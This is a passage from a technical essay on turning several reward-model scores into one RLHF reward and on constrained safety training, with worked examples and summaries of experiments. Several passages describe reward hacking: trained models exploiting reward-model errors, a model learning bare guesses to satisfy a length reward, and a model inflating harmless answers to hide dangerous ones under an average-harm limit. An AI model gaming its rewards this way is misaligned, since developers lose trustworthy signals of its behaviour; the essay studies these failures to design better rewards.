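A dangerous response counts as good if the reference is more dangerous. If the reference is a refusal that is already as harmless as possible, a perfectly harmless response gets a probability of only about 0.5, because annotators who see no difference must still pick one. This doesn't affect comparisons between two harmless responses, since the factor of 0.5 cancels, but it means the probability is not the chance that the response is safe.

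A developer might prefer to call a response good if it beats a randomly chosen response rather than a particular one, which gives a different reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the log-odds of beating a random opponent are at least the Bradley-Terry score minus a constant, but the two need not be equal. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to score −3 or 3. A response scoring −3 wins half the time against an opponent scoring −3 and almost never against one scoring 3, so it wins 25% of the time overall. Against a single reference at the average score of 0, it would win 5% of the time. The log-probabilities are −1.4 and −3.0, so the single reference penalises this response much more.

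When a criterion has a natural boundary, absolute labels remove the need to choose a reference. For example, one could train a model to estimate the probability that a response is safe directly from the safe-or-unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues collected.

### Annotators' errors can coincide

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't determine the probability that a response is good on every criterion without an assumption about how the judgements interact. Their assumption allows helpful responses to be less harmless on average, because it concerns only the uncertainty that remains once the response is fixed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute that uncertainty to the choice of annotator.

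Suppose annotators compare two answers to a question about drug interactions with a reference answer, judging helpfulness and harmlessness. 60% of annotators judge answer A better than the reference on both criteria. The other 40% judge it worse on both because they misread one sentence as recommending a dangerous dose. For answer B, 30% of annotators miss the key instruction and judge it unhelpful, and a different 30% overlook a warning and judge it harmful.

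| | Helpful | Harmless | Product | Actual share judging it good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

The log-sigmoid sum favours B by a factor of 1.36, although A is 1.5 times as likely to satisfy an annotator on both criteria. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, because the two reward models already give the right probabilities for their own criteria.

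In general, the probability of being good on both criteria can range from p_h + p_s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p_h and p_s. It reaches the upper limit when everyone who approves of a response on the stricter criterion also approves of it on the other. In that case, the right rule is the weakest-criterion rule, which ranks responses by the lower of their two probabilities.

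This range is narrow when at least one probability is close to 1. In Wang and colleagues' example, the probability of being good on both criteria is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the first response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second, so the first ranks higher whatever the correlation. The range is much wider in relative terms for poor responses. If both probabilities are 0.1, the product is 0.01, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Dependence also doesn't affect the result if it raises every response's joint probability by the same factor, because normalising the probabilities cancels that factor.

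There is evidence that ratings on different criteria influence each other, which is known as the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay and the severity of each judge, the remaining deviations had an average correlation of 0.26 between competencies. Trained human raters showed correlations of 0.36 to 0.59 on two sets of English essays. These figures only roughly indicate how far the independence assumption fails, because the deviations may include real features of an essay that the statistical model missed.

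Judging each criterion separately makes the scores less correlated. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models about each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If two yes-or-no judgements are each favourable 60% of the time, the probability that both are favourable is 0.43 at a correlation of 0.31 and 0.40 at 0.16, compared with 0.36 if they are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgements in its main tests, to avoid halo effects.

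The product is exact if a developer redefines the goal as approval by two annotators drawn independently at random, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. By that standard, B is the better answer about drugs. But a user reads the whole answer, and one person is more likely to find A both helpful and harmless. To estimate that probability, a developer has to ask the same people both questions.

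### Conditioning or maximising

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model that gave only its highest-scoring responses would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Conditioning preserves variety because it removes only the responses that fail the requirement. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, conditioning removes responses containing swear words and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that developers using RLHF usually don't want to maximise the reward without limit.

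The distinction gets smaller as β shrinks, and at β = 0.01 the result is close to maximisation. A response then has to pass the equivalent of 100 judgements in a row, so one with a 90% chance of being good gains a factor of about 130,000 over one with an 80% chance.

A developer could also train on the probability that a response is good instead of the logarithm of that probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a family of objectives that apply an increasing function to the probability of beating an opponent, average the result and subtract a KL penalty. Using the log-odds gives ordinary RLHF, and using the probability itself maximises the win rate. The log-sigmoid reward uses the logarithm, with the reference response as the only opponent. The table shows how much each choice multiplies a response's odds when its chance of winning rises, with β = 1.

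| Rise in the chance of winning | Log-odds (raw score) | Logarithm (log-sigmoid) | Probability (sigmoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 1.01 |
| 0.45 to 0.90 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.57 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Fu and colleagues use the probability, averaged over several reference responses if available. Adding such probabilities across criteria gives the expected number of criteria on which the response is good, even if the judgements are not independent. But, as with quantiles, the sum no longer expresses "and", because a high value on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. Whether to add probabilities or their logarithms depends on whether a response that fails on one criterion still has value.

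### Is "and" the right goal?

The case for requiring a response to be good on every criterion is clearest when a raw sum favours extremes. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car. Full instructions score 3 points above the helpfulness reference and 3 below the harmlessness reference, while a refusal scores 3 below on helpfulness and 3 above on harmlessness. A cautious partial answer scores half a point below each reference. The raw sums are 0, 0 and −1, so the partial answer comes last. Under the log-sigmoid sum, it comes first, with a weight about 3.2 times that of either extreme.

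*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses rules such as the geometric mean instead of a plain average, because averaging can let a model maximise one easy property while ruining another. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that fixed weighted sums can steer training towards easier criteria even when each reward is sound, and proposes a "soft conjunction" instead.

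Requiring a response to be good on every criterion is less suitable when some criteria are minor. Suppose a developer uses ten criteria, one of which is neat formatting. If a response has a 0.8 chance of being good on each criterion, the product of those chances is 0.107. Another response has a 0.9 chance on each of the nine important criteria but only 0.25 on formatting, so its product is 0.097. The first response gets the higher log-sigmoid sum, although it is worse on everything except formatting.

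Weights would correct this, but Wang and colleagues write that weighting the transformed sum has no clear motivation or interpretation, and they adjust the reference levels instead. But a whole-number weight can be interpreted as repeating the judgement, as with log quantiles. If each important criterion has a weight of 5 and formatting has a weight of 1, five independent annotators must approve the response on each important criterion and only one on formatting. With these weights, the second response in the example clearly wins. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of items, uses a weighted geometric mean of normalised scores, and cautions that this doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

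Even without weights, conjunction allows a gain on one criterion to make up for a small loss on another. If harmlessness and helpfulness both start at 0.9, their product is 0.81. A drop in harmlessness to 0.85 is acceptable if helpfulness rises to 0.953. A drop to 0.8 is never acceptable, because the product would be at most 0.8 even if helpfulness were certain. A developer who would accept the larger drop for a much more helpful answer needs a different rule.

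The acceptable loss should also depend on the harm involved, which these probabilities don't measure. A rude remark and instructions for a lethal poison might each lose to a polite refusal 99% of the time, and the log-sigmoid transform would then give both the same harmlessness reward of −4.6. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which instead penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity while rewarding helpfulness. This requires judgements of how bad each response is, which harmlessness comparisons don't provide.

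## What the log-sigmoid sum leaves open and how it performed

Subtracting a reference score removes the effect of each reward model's arbitrary zero point, but the log-sigmoid sum still depends on the unit of each model's scores. Suppose the centred scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are 1 and −1 respectively for response P, and −1.2 and 1 for response Q.

| | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Higher |
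|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −1.63 | −1.78 | P |
| Harmlessness scores doubled | −2.44 | −1.59 | Q |

Doubling the harmlessness scores lowers P's predicted chance of beating the harmlessness reference from 27% to 12% and raises Q's from 73% to 88%, which reverses the ranking of P and Q.

Multiplying both reward models' scores by the same factor can also change which response the log-sigmoid sum favours. With a sum of raw scores, doubling both never changes which of two responses training favours. Suppose response R is exactly at both references, and response S is 4 points above the helpfulness reference and 1 point below the harmlessness reference. The log-sigmoid sum is −1.39 for R and −1.33 for S, so it favours S. If all the scores double, R stays at −1.39 and S falls to −2.13, so the sum favours R. Stretching the scores further brings the rule closer to one that counts only shortfalls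 below the references, while shrinking them brings it closer to a plain sum.

### Checking and correcting the win probabilities

The log-sigmoid sum at least has a clear standard for the right unit. In its derivation, the sigmoid of a centred score represents the share of annotators who would prefer the response to the reference, so 27% and 12% can't both be right for P. The sum expresses "good on every criterion" only if the models are calibrated, meaning that their predicted shares match annotators' actual choices.

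Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for several kinds of ranking. For pairs, it means that when a model gives a response a 70% chance of being chosen, people choose it 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions, takes the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group, and averages these differences weighted by group size. For example, if a model predicts 75% on average for 600 pairs and 95% for another 400, but annotators choose the predicted response only 70% and 80% of the time, the differences are 5 and 15 percentage points and the error is 9 points. This check needs only one annotator's choice per pair because it averages over many pairs.

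The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score difference by a number T before applying the sigmoid. The developer chooses the T that makes a set of held-out choices most probable. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fits a separate T for each scorer on 11,026 pairs and measures the remaining errors on 11,535 others. Doubling a model's scores also doubles the best T, so the probabilities stay the same. After centring and temperature scaling, a separate positive affine transform of each reward model's scores therefore no longer affects the log-sigmoid sum.

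Standardising also does this, but it takes the unit from the spread of the model's own responses, whereas temperature scaling takes it from people's choices. The temperature-scaled unit still measures agreement between annotators, so it doesn't reflect how severe a harm is.

A single temperature can't correct every error. In the example above, the 75% predictions need a T of about 1.3 and the 95% predictions need a T of about 2.1. Isotonic regression is more flexible. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains, it fits a step function that never decreases, so it can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The steps cause two problems for log-sigmoid training. Responses on the same step get the same probability, so the model can't learn from the difference between them. If none of the held-out responses on the lowest step won, that step gets a probability of zero, whose logarithm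 is minus infinity.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but make large errors on particular kinds of prompts. Suppose a harmlessness model predicts 80% for many medical pairs and for as many general ones, while the true rates are 95% and 65%. The average is correct, so the model passes the check and the best T is 1, but its scores are too close together on medical prompts and too far apart on general ones.

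The held-out pairs also need to resemble the comparisons the transform relies on, between the trained model's responses and the reference. If the harmlessness reference is a standard refusal, a dataset with few such refusals is a poor test of whether the probabilities for these comparisons are right. Training makes this worse by moving the model's responses away from those that annotators originally compared. A developer could periodically collect new comparisons between the current model's responses and the reference.

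### How well calibrated reward models are

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities that each response was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the benchmark. The correlation was strongest for detecting off-topic answers and for safety, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

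Doubling a model's scores changes its calibration but not its accuracy, so a perfect correlation between the two would have been surprising. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on language-model training to future work. Their test checks a model's confidence against the benchmark's correct answers, not against the share of annotators who prefer a response.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models, each of which picks one response in a pair, so that the share of models picking a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models were often noticeably better calibrated than any single model of this kind, and the gains tapered off at around six. A single model of this kind can only predict 0% or 100%, so this doesn't show that an ensemble would be better calibrated than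 a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) finds that fine-tuning language-model judges on the distribution of people's preferences calibrates them better than adjusting an existing judge's outputs. It is less clear whether this holds for Bradley-Terry reward models, since their training loss already rewards accurate probabilities.

### The reference level acts as a weight

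Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the developer has to choose a reference level for each criterion. Lowering a criterion's reference raises every response's chance of beating it, so that criterion saturates sooner and training focuses more on the others. The table shows how lowering the harmlessness reference by 2 points changes the value per point of a small gain in harmlessness.

| Harmlessness score | Value before | Value after | Change |
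|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the original reference | 0.993 | 0.953 | −4% |
| At the original reference | 0.500 | 0.119 | −76% |
| 5 points above the original reference | 0.0067 | 0.0009 | −86% |

An ordinary weight would have reduced all three values by the same percentage. Lowering the reference barely changes the penalty for very harmful responses, which suits a developer who wants a less cautious model but not a dangerous one. However, no reference level can make a point worth more than 1. If a response scores far below both references, the exchange rate stays close to one to one, even if the developer wants a different one.

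For less extreme responses, a small shift in the reference can change which one ranks higher. If the harmlessness reference for P and Q above were one point higher, P's sum would be −2.44 and Q's would be −2.16, so Q would rank higher even with the same reward models.

Wang and colleagues suggest a reference that represents a good response, is realistic for the model to reach, and lies where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Such a refusal isn't a useful standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores.

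They chose lower references when combining the two criteria because a response that has to satisfy both is less likely to saturate either. They used the median for both criteria in best-of-k sampling, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

Using a percentile as the reference value can give a criterion more weight on prompts where its scores vary more. Wang and colleagues estimate the percentile by predicting the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a prompt, then adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. For the 75th percentile, the multiple is about 0.7. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the reference is 0.7 points above the mean on the first and 2.1 on the second. For an average response, a small increase in helpfulness raises the transformed score by 0.67 times that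 amount on the first prompt and 0.89 times on the second.

### Wang and colleagues' experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on PaLM-2-XXS, a small language model from Google. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data to get the reference policy. Their two reward models were based on T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. They trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 20,000 steps at many strengths of the KL penalty. They also tried best-of-k sampling with k up to 191.

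The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness. The researchers tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported those that did best on their evaluation. Because the transform flattens high scores, training on the transformed sum changes the model less at the same β. They therefore used smaller values of β for the transformed sum, roughly 0.014 to 0.11, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for the raw sum with w at 0.6. They then compared the models by how far each had moved from the reference policy.

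A response counted as a success if it scored above the reference policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores came from a larger reward model, T5-XXL, which was not used to train the policy. If the two scores were independent, 25% of the reference policy's responses would succeed. The actual share is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues found that the two scores were negatively correlated in that policy.

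The transformed sum had a clearly higher success rate than the best raw sum, both in best-of-k sampling and in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage at low KL divergence mainly to the requirement that responses do well on both criteria, since a model that has barely changed has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models. Best-of-k supports this explanation because it shifts the output by a KL divergence of at most 4.3, even with 191 samples, and involves no training that could favour one reward over the other. The transformed sum also selected responses with more balanced scores, while the raw sum more often selected responses with one high score and one much lower one.

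At high KL divergence, the raw sum's success rate fell as training moved the model further, and the transformed sum's success rate was much higher. The raw sum encouraged responses with extremely high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. To also keep its helpfulness score up, the model exploited errors in the helpfulness reward model more than it did when trained on helpfulness alone. The log-sigmoid transform reduces the incentive for extremely high scores by flattening the top of the scale.

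The same effect appeared when Wang and colleagues trained on one criterion at a time. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores formatted more of their answers as lists, and models trained on raw harmlessness scores more often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transform made both patterns less common. It also gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence, as judged by T5-XXL and by a separate PaLM 2 model prompted to compare responses.

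They then tested the two parts of the transform separately for helpfulness only. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since each prompt's offset cancels anyway. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than using the raw scores, probably because the result then depended on each prompt's arbitrary offset.

These experiments are good evidence that the transform can outperform a raw sum, but the evaluation favours it somewhat. A response counts as a success only if it does well on both criteria, which is what the transform is designed to achieve. T5-XXL also learned from the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so it may share errors from that data. The PaLM 2 judge doesn't have this problem, but the results for joint success rely on T5-XXL.

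Wang and colleagues chose their reference levels based on the weights that worked best for the raw sum, so the experiments also don't show that reference levels can replace a search over weights. They set equal references for best-of-k, where equal weights were best, and raised the helpfulness reference for reinforcement learning, where the best w was 0.6. They acknowledge that these choices were probably not optimal, and a better search might have increased the transform's advantage. The results come from one small policy and one pair of datasets, so it is unclear how far they extend to larger models or other criteria.

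### A steeper penalty below a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, propose a transform that can penalise low scores more heavily. It draws on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people benefit from a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less, from an enormous benefit for someone who has none to almost nothing for someone who has plenty. For a score r and a threshold τ, the transformed score is

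b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

((r − τ + 1)^(1 − g) − 1) / (1 − g) if r > τ

where b sets the penalty below the threshold and g determines how quickly gains above it diminish. When g is 1, the second expression becomes log(r − τ + 1).

After a search, they chose b = 2, g = 1 and τ = 0. They applied the transform only to harmlessness and added the raw helpfulness score. Below the threshold, one point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness. Four points above it, another point of harmlessness is worth a fifth of a point of helpfulness. Unlike the log-sigmoid transform, this one uses the same threshold for every prompt, although comparisons don't determine where zero falls on each prompt's scale.

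They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same Anthropic data and compared it with a model trained on the unweighted raw sum. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed rewards won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, as scored by a language-model judge. The judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties. When they set b to 1, which removed the extra penalty, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model often avoided answering. When they set g to 0, which removed the diminishing returns, the win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness.

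The parameter search casts doubt on whether the shape of the transform caused these gains. With b = 1 and g = 0, both expressions in the formula reduce to r − τ, so the transform only adds the same constant to every score, which can't change the optimal policy. One of these runs added 3 points to every helpfulness score and left harmlessness unchanged. Its win rates against the baseline were 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as for the chosen transform. Across four other runs that only added a constant, harmlessness win rates ranged from 47% to 67%. Much of the variation between settings may therefore come from the training process, such as how quickly the algorithm's estimate of the average reward adapts to the constant.

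The results also varied greatly with the threshold. With b and g at their chosen values, a threshold of −1 gave win rates of 50% on harmlessness and 66% on helpfulness, while a threshold of 5 gave 60% and 9%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report the same main results in their 2026 workshop version and acknowledge this sensitivity. Neither version compares the transform with a log-sigmoid sum or with a raw sum whose weights had been tuned, so it's unclear whether giving harmlessness more weight would have worked as well.

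### Tests with other kinds of scores

Other recent experiments test the log-sigmoid sum less directly, because their scores don't come from Bradley-Terry models of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *C-MORAL*'s molecule-design task, training on a plain average of the property scores made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. A geometric mean worked better, and first passing the scores through a sigmoid raised a measure of success from 39.7% to 48.9%. The logarithm of a geometric mean of sigmoids is the average of the log-sigmoids, so this rule ranks molecules the same way as a log-sigmoid sum. The result supports penalising a low score on any one criterion, though the sigmoid may also have helped by putting properties with different units on a common scale.

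Saturation can also slow training. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, compared a raw score with its sigmoid in an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward. When the sigmoid scores were near 0 or 1, the outputs in a group received almost the same reward, and learning effectively stalled. The log-sigmoid transform avoids this for poor responses but would still give very good ones nearly identical rewards, which is partly intended.

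GRPO has the opposite problem, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose four responses have centred scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a single criterion. Their log-sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.05, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.92. Training would then strongly discourage a response that beats the reference 95% of the time. The transform still reduces the influence of a saturated criterion when another criterion varies within the group, but it no longer shifts training effort from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones. Wang and colleagues used PPO without this standardisation, so their results may not hold for GRPO.

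The transform makes even less difference when each score is either 0 or 1. When a score has only two possible values, applying any increasing function to it is the same as multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. If two such scores use the same reference level, their log-sigmoid sum is therefore the plain sum, rescaled and shifted, and GRPO computes identical advantages from both sums.

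Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how badly a plain sum can work in this situation. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. It solved 22.0% of new problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained only on correctness. Rewarding a response only if it was both correct and short gave almost the same result, 21.9%.

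Measuring only the share of responses that were both correct and short would have hidden this failure, because that share was higher with the plain sum (20.7%) than after training on correctness alone (11.8%). Li and colleagues' method gives full credit to short correct answers, half credit to long correct ones and none to wrong ones. With this method, the model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, and 33.2% of its responses were both correct and short. Partial credit for long correct answers probably helped because the untrained model almost never gave a correct answer in under 200 tokens. If the reward had required both from the start, the model would have had little to learn from except lucky guesses.

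## Replacing the exchange rate by a threshold

The methods so far turn several scores into one reward, so the developer has to decide, through a weight or a transform, how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. Constrained training keeps the scores apart. The developer maximises helpfulness and sets a limit on harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, state the problem as follows, where h is the helpfulness score, c is a harm score that is higher for worse responses, and τ is the limit:

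maximise expected h − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to expected c ≤ τ

Both expectations are averages over prompts and responses. If at least one policy has an expected harm strictly below τ, the best policy has a familiar form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((h − λ·c) / β)

Here λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a weight on harm that training has to find. The result is therefore the optimal policy for some weighted sum, but the developer sets the threshold τ, and the exchange rate follows from it.

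### What the constrained problem is invariant to

Suppose retraining turns every harm score c into a·c + b, with a positive, and the developer changes the limit from τ to a·τ + b. Each policy's expected harm changes by the same formula, so a policy meets the new limit exactly when it met the old one. The allowed policies and the objective are unchanged, so the best policy is too. The multiplier changes from λ to λ/a without anyone adjusting it.

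The offset b can even differ between prompts. Training changes the responses but not the prompts, so the offsets add the same average amount to every policy's expected harm, and the developer can shift the limit by that amount. However, a factor a that differs between prompts changes the problem.

The scale of the helpfulness score matters only relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying h and β by the same number multiplies the whole objective by that number and does not change the limit, so the best policy stays the same.

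This example again uses two responses, where A leads B by 1.5 points on helpfulness and B leads A by 1.2 on harmlessness. A has a harm score of 1.2, B has a score of 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. With β at 1, training on helpfulness alone would raise A's share to 82%. If the limit on expected harm is 0.6, A's share can be at most 50%, which is its share under the best policy. The implied weight on harm is 1.25. Doubling the harm scores and the limit leaves A's share at 50% and halves the implied weight. If the developer forgets to double the limit, A's share can be at most 25%.

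A limit of zero avoids this last problem, because zero times any factor is still zero. This helps only if zero has a definite meaning on the harm scale.

### Average harm depends on the shape of the scale

A nonlinear change to the harm score can turn an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses have a harm score of −1 and 5% have a score of 10. The average is −0.45, which meets a limit of 0. If a retrained harm model raises the −1 scores to −0.2 and leaves the others at 10, the responses are still ranked the same way, but the average is 0.31 and the policy violates the limit.

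A limit on the average harm score lets safe responses offset dangerous ones. A limit of 0 allows up to 9.1% of responses to be dangerous in the original version, and up to 2.0% in the retrained version. If the harm model instead became overconfident and gave the safe responses −5, the same limit would allow up to 33%. A language model could also exploit this by making its harmless answers look even more harmless, which would let it give a larger share of dangerous ones.

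Dai and colleagues first aimed for every response to every prompt to have a harm score c of at most zero. Any increasing transform that keeps zero at zero preserves this condition. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it for all possible responses, however, so they limited the average score instead and added an adjustable constant d, requiring expected c + d ≤ 0. They intended d to control the probability of harmful responses, but its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If d is 0.5, safe responses score −1 and harmful ones score 10, the limit allows up to 4.5% of responses to be harmful. If safe responses score −0.2 instead, no policy can meet the limit, even one that is always safe.

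### Limiting how often harm occurs

A developer can instead limit the share of responses whose harm score c exceeds a threshold t. Transforming the scores with a strictly increasing function m doesn't change this share, as long as the developer also replaces t with m(t), because m(c) > m(t) exactly when c > t.

This limit fits the same formulation if the harm score is replaced by an indicator cost, which is 1 for a response that scores above t and 0 for any other. The average cost is then the violation rate, so setting τ to 0.01 means that at most one response in 100 may score above t.

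In the formula for the best policy, the indicator cost divides the odds of every harmful response against any harmless one by the same factor, exp(λ/β). Suppose training on helpfulness alone produces harmful responses 10% of the time on every prompt. Cutting this to 1% lowers the odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds of a rude remark and of instructions for a poison both fall by that factor. To treat them differently, the developer needs a second, lower limit on the frequency of severe harm.

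Indicator costs also give the training algorithm less to learn from. At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no violation, so comparing their responses gives no information about how to reduce the rate further. The raw harm score still differs between a borderline response and a clearly safe one.

### What a high-confidence limit guarantees

Training and testing use only a sample of responses, so a model can meet a limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It splits the prompts into two sets and works in two steps:

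- Using one set, it trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average harm plus a multiple of the standard deviation must be at most τ.
- Using the other set, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected harm, based on Student's t-test. It returns the model only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

With large samples, the probability of returning a model whose expected harm exceeds the limit is at most about δ, which the user chooses. This guarantee limits average harm, not how often harm occurs. For example, the model that gives dangerous responses 5% of the time has an average harm of −0.45. If a sample of 40 responses contains two dangerous ones, the 95% upper bound on average harm is about 0.20, so the model fails a limit of 0. With 50 dangerous responses in 1,000, the bound is −0.33. The model now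 passes because there is enough data to conclude that its average harm is below 0, although one response in 20 is still dangerous.

A developer can test the violation rate in the same way by assigning a cost of 1 to each harmful response and 0 to every other response. An exact calculation is better than a t-test, because a t-test would show no uncertainty if the sample had no violations. If none of 300 held-out responses is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, since a model with a rate of 1% would produce no harmful responses in a sample of that size only 4.9% of the time.

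### Requiring less harm at every level

A limit on how often harm exceeds a single level t does not control how far above t it goes. First-order stochastic dominance instead requires that, for every t, the new model's harm score exceeds t no more often than the reference policy's does. Increasing transforms of the harm score preserve each of these comparisons, and therefore the whole condition. The condition holds exactly when the new model's average harm is no higher than the reference policy's under every increasing transform of the score.

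The following example shows how dominance differs from a limit on the average.

| | Harm of −1 | Harm of 2 | Harm of 10 | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.70 |
| New model | 98% | 0% | 2% | −0.78 |

The new model has the lower average, but dominance rules it out because it exceeds a harm level of 5 in 2% of cases and the reference policy never does. If a retrained harm model scored the worst responses at 20 instead of 10, the new model's average would rise to −0.58, above the reference policy's.

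In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) base a training method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) on this idea. Exact dominance is hard to optimise, so they use an approximation. For each quantile, they subtract the new model's harm score from the reference policy's, replace negative differences with zero, and average the results. The average must be at least κ, which they set to 10.

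This approximation loses the invariance, because doubling the harm scores doubles the average and makes κ half as strict. It also ignores any quantile at which the new model is worse. In the table, the new model scores 0.24 for improving 8% of the quantiles by 3 points, with no deduction for worsening the top 2% by 8 points. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint lowers average harm by at least κ if no quantile gets worse. They say such worsening typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

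RAD can also weight the quantiles. Counting only the highest ones targets the average harm of the worst responses, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the resulting models with one trained under an expected-harm limit of −10. The reference policy's average harm was about 0, so that limit and RAD's required similar reductions.

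| Training | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% |
| Expected-harm limit | 93% |
| RAD, all quantiles weighted equally | 92% |
| RAD, only the worst responses | 97% |

With equal weights, RAD should resemble an expected-harm limit, because the average improvement across quantiles equals the fall in average harm if no quantile gets worse. The version that counts only the worst responses had higher average harm than the model with the expected-harm limit, but its worst responses were less harmful. The reward model also scored it as less helpful.

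The harm model that guided training also produced these shares. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than the model with the expected-harm limit in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. Among the versions that emphasise the worst responses without ignoring the rest, the largest margin was 30.4% to 20.7%. Each version had only three training runs, so the evidence for an advantage is modest.

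### Fixing the zero with safe-or-unsafe labels

A threshold on the harm score needs a point on the scale with a known meaning. Dai and colleagues obtained one from their safe-or-unsafe labels, where "safe" meant that a response posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For a pair in which one response is more harmful, the loss is

−log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse · c_worse) − log σ(s_better · c_better)

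where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one, y₀, on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose harm score is fixed at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c − 0), or σ(c). The probability that y₀ is more harmful than y is σ(−c). An unsafe label counts as a vote for the first outcome and a safe label as a vote for the second, so in both cases the probability of the label is σ(s·c). Nobody has to write y₀.

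Suppose two responses are both safe and the model scores them −1 and −3. The comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss and the labels contribute 0.36. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the comparison's contribution at 0.13 but raises the labels' contribution to 6.1. With the labels, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores therefore changes the loss, so a harm score of 0 means the same thing for a cooking question as for a legal one.

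If the model fits the labels well, σ(c) is the share of annotators who would call the response unsafe, so they are evenly split at c = 0. A developer who wants a stricter boundary could set it at c = −3, where about 5% would call the response unsafe. This reading is approximate because the same scores also have to fit the comparisons, and people may be more consistent at one task than the other.

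HC-RLHF leaves out the label terms and trains its harm model only on comparisons, which do not determine the zero point of its scores. It can establish with high confidence that a model's average harm score is below 0, but 0 may not be the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Stopping where a score stops being reliable

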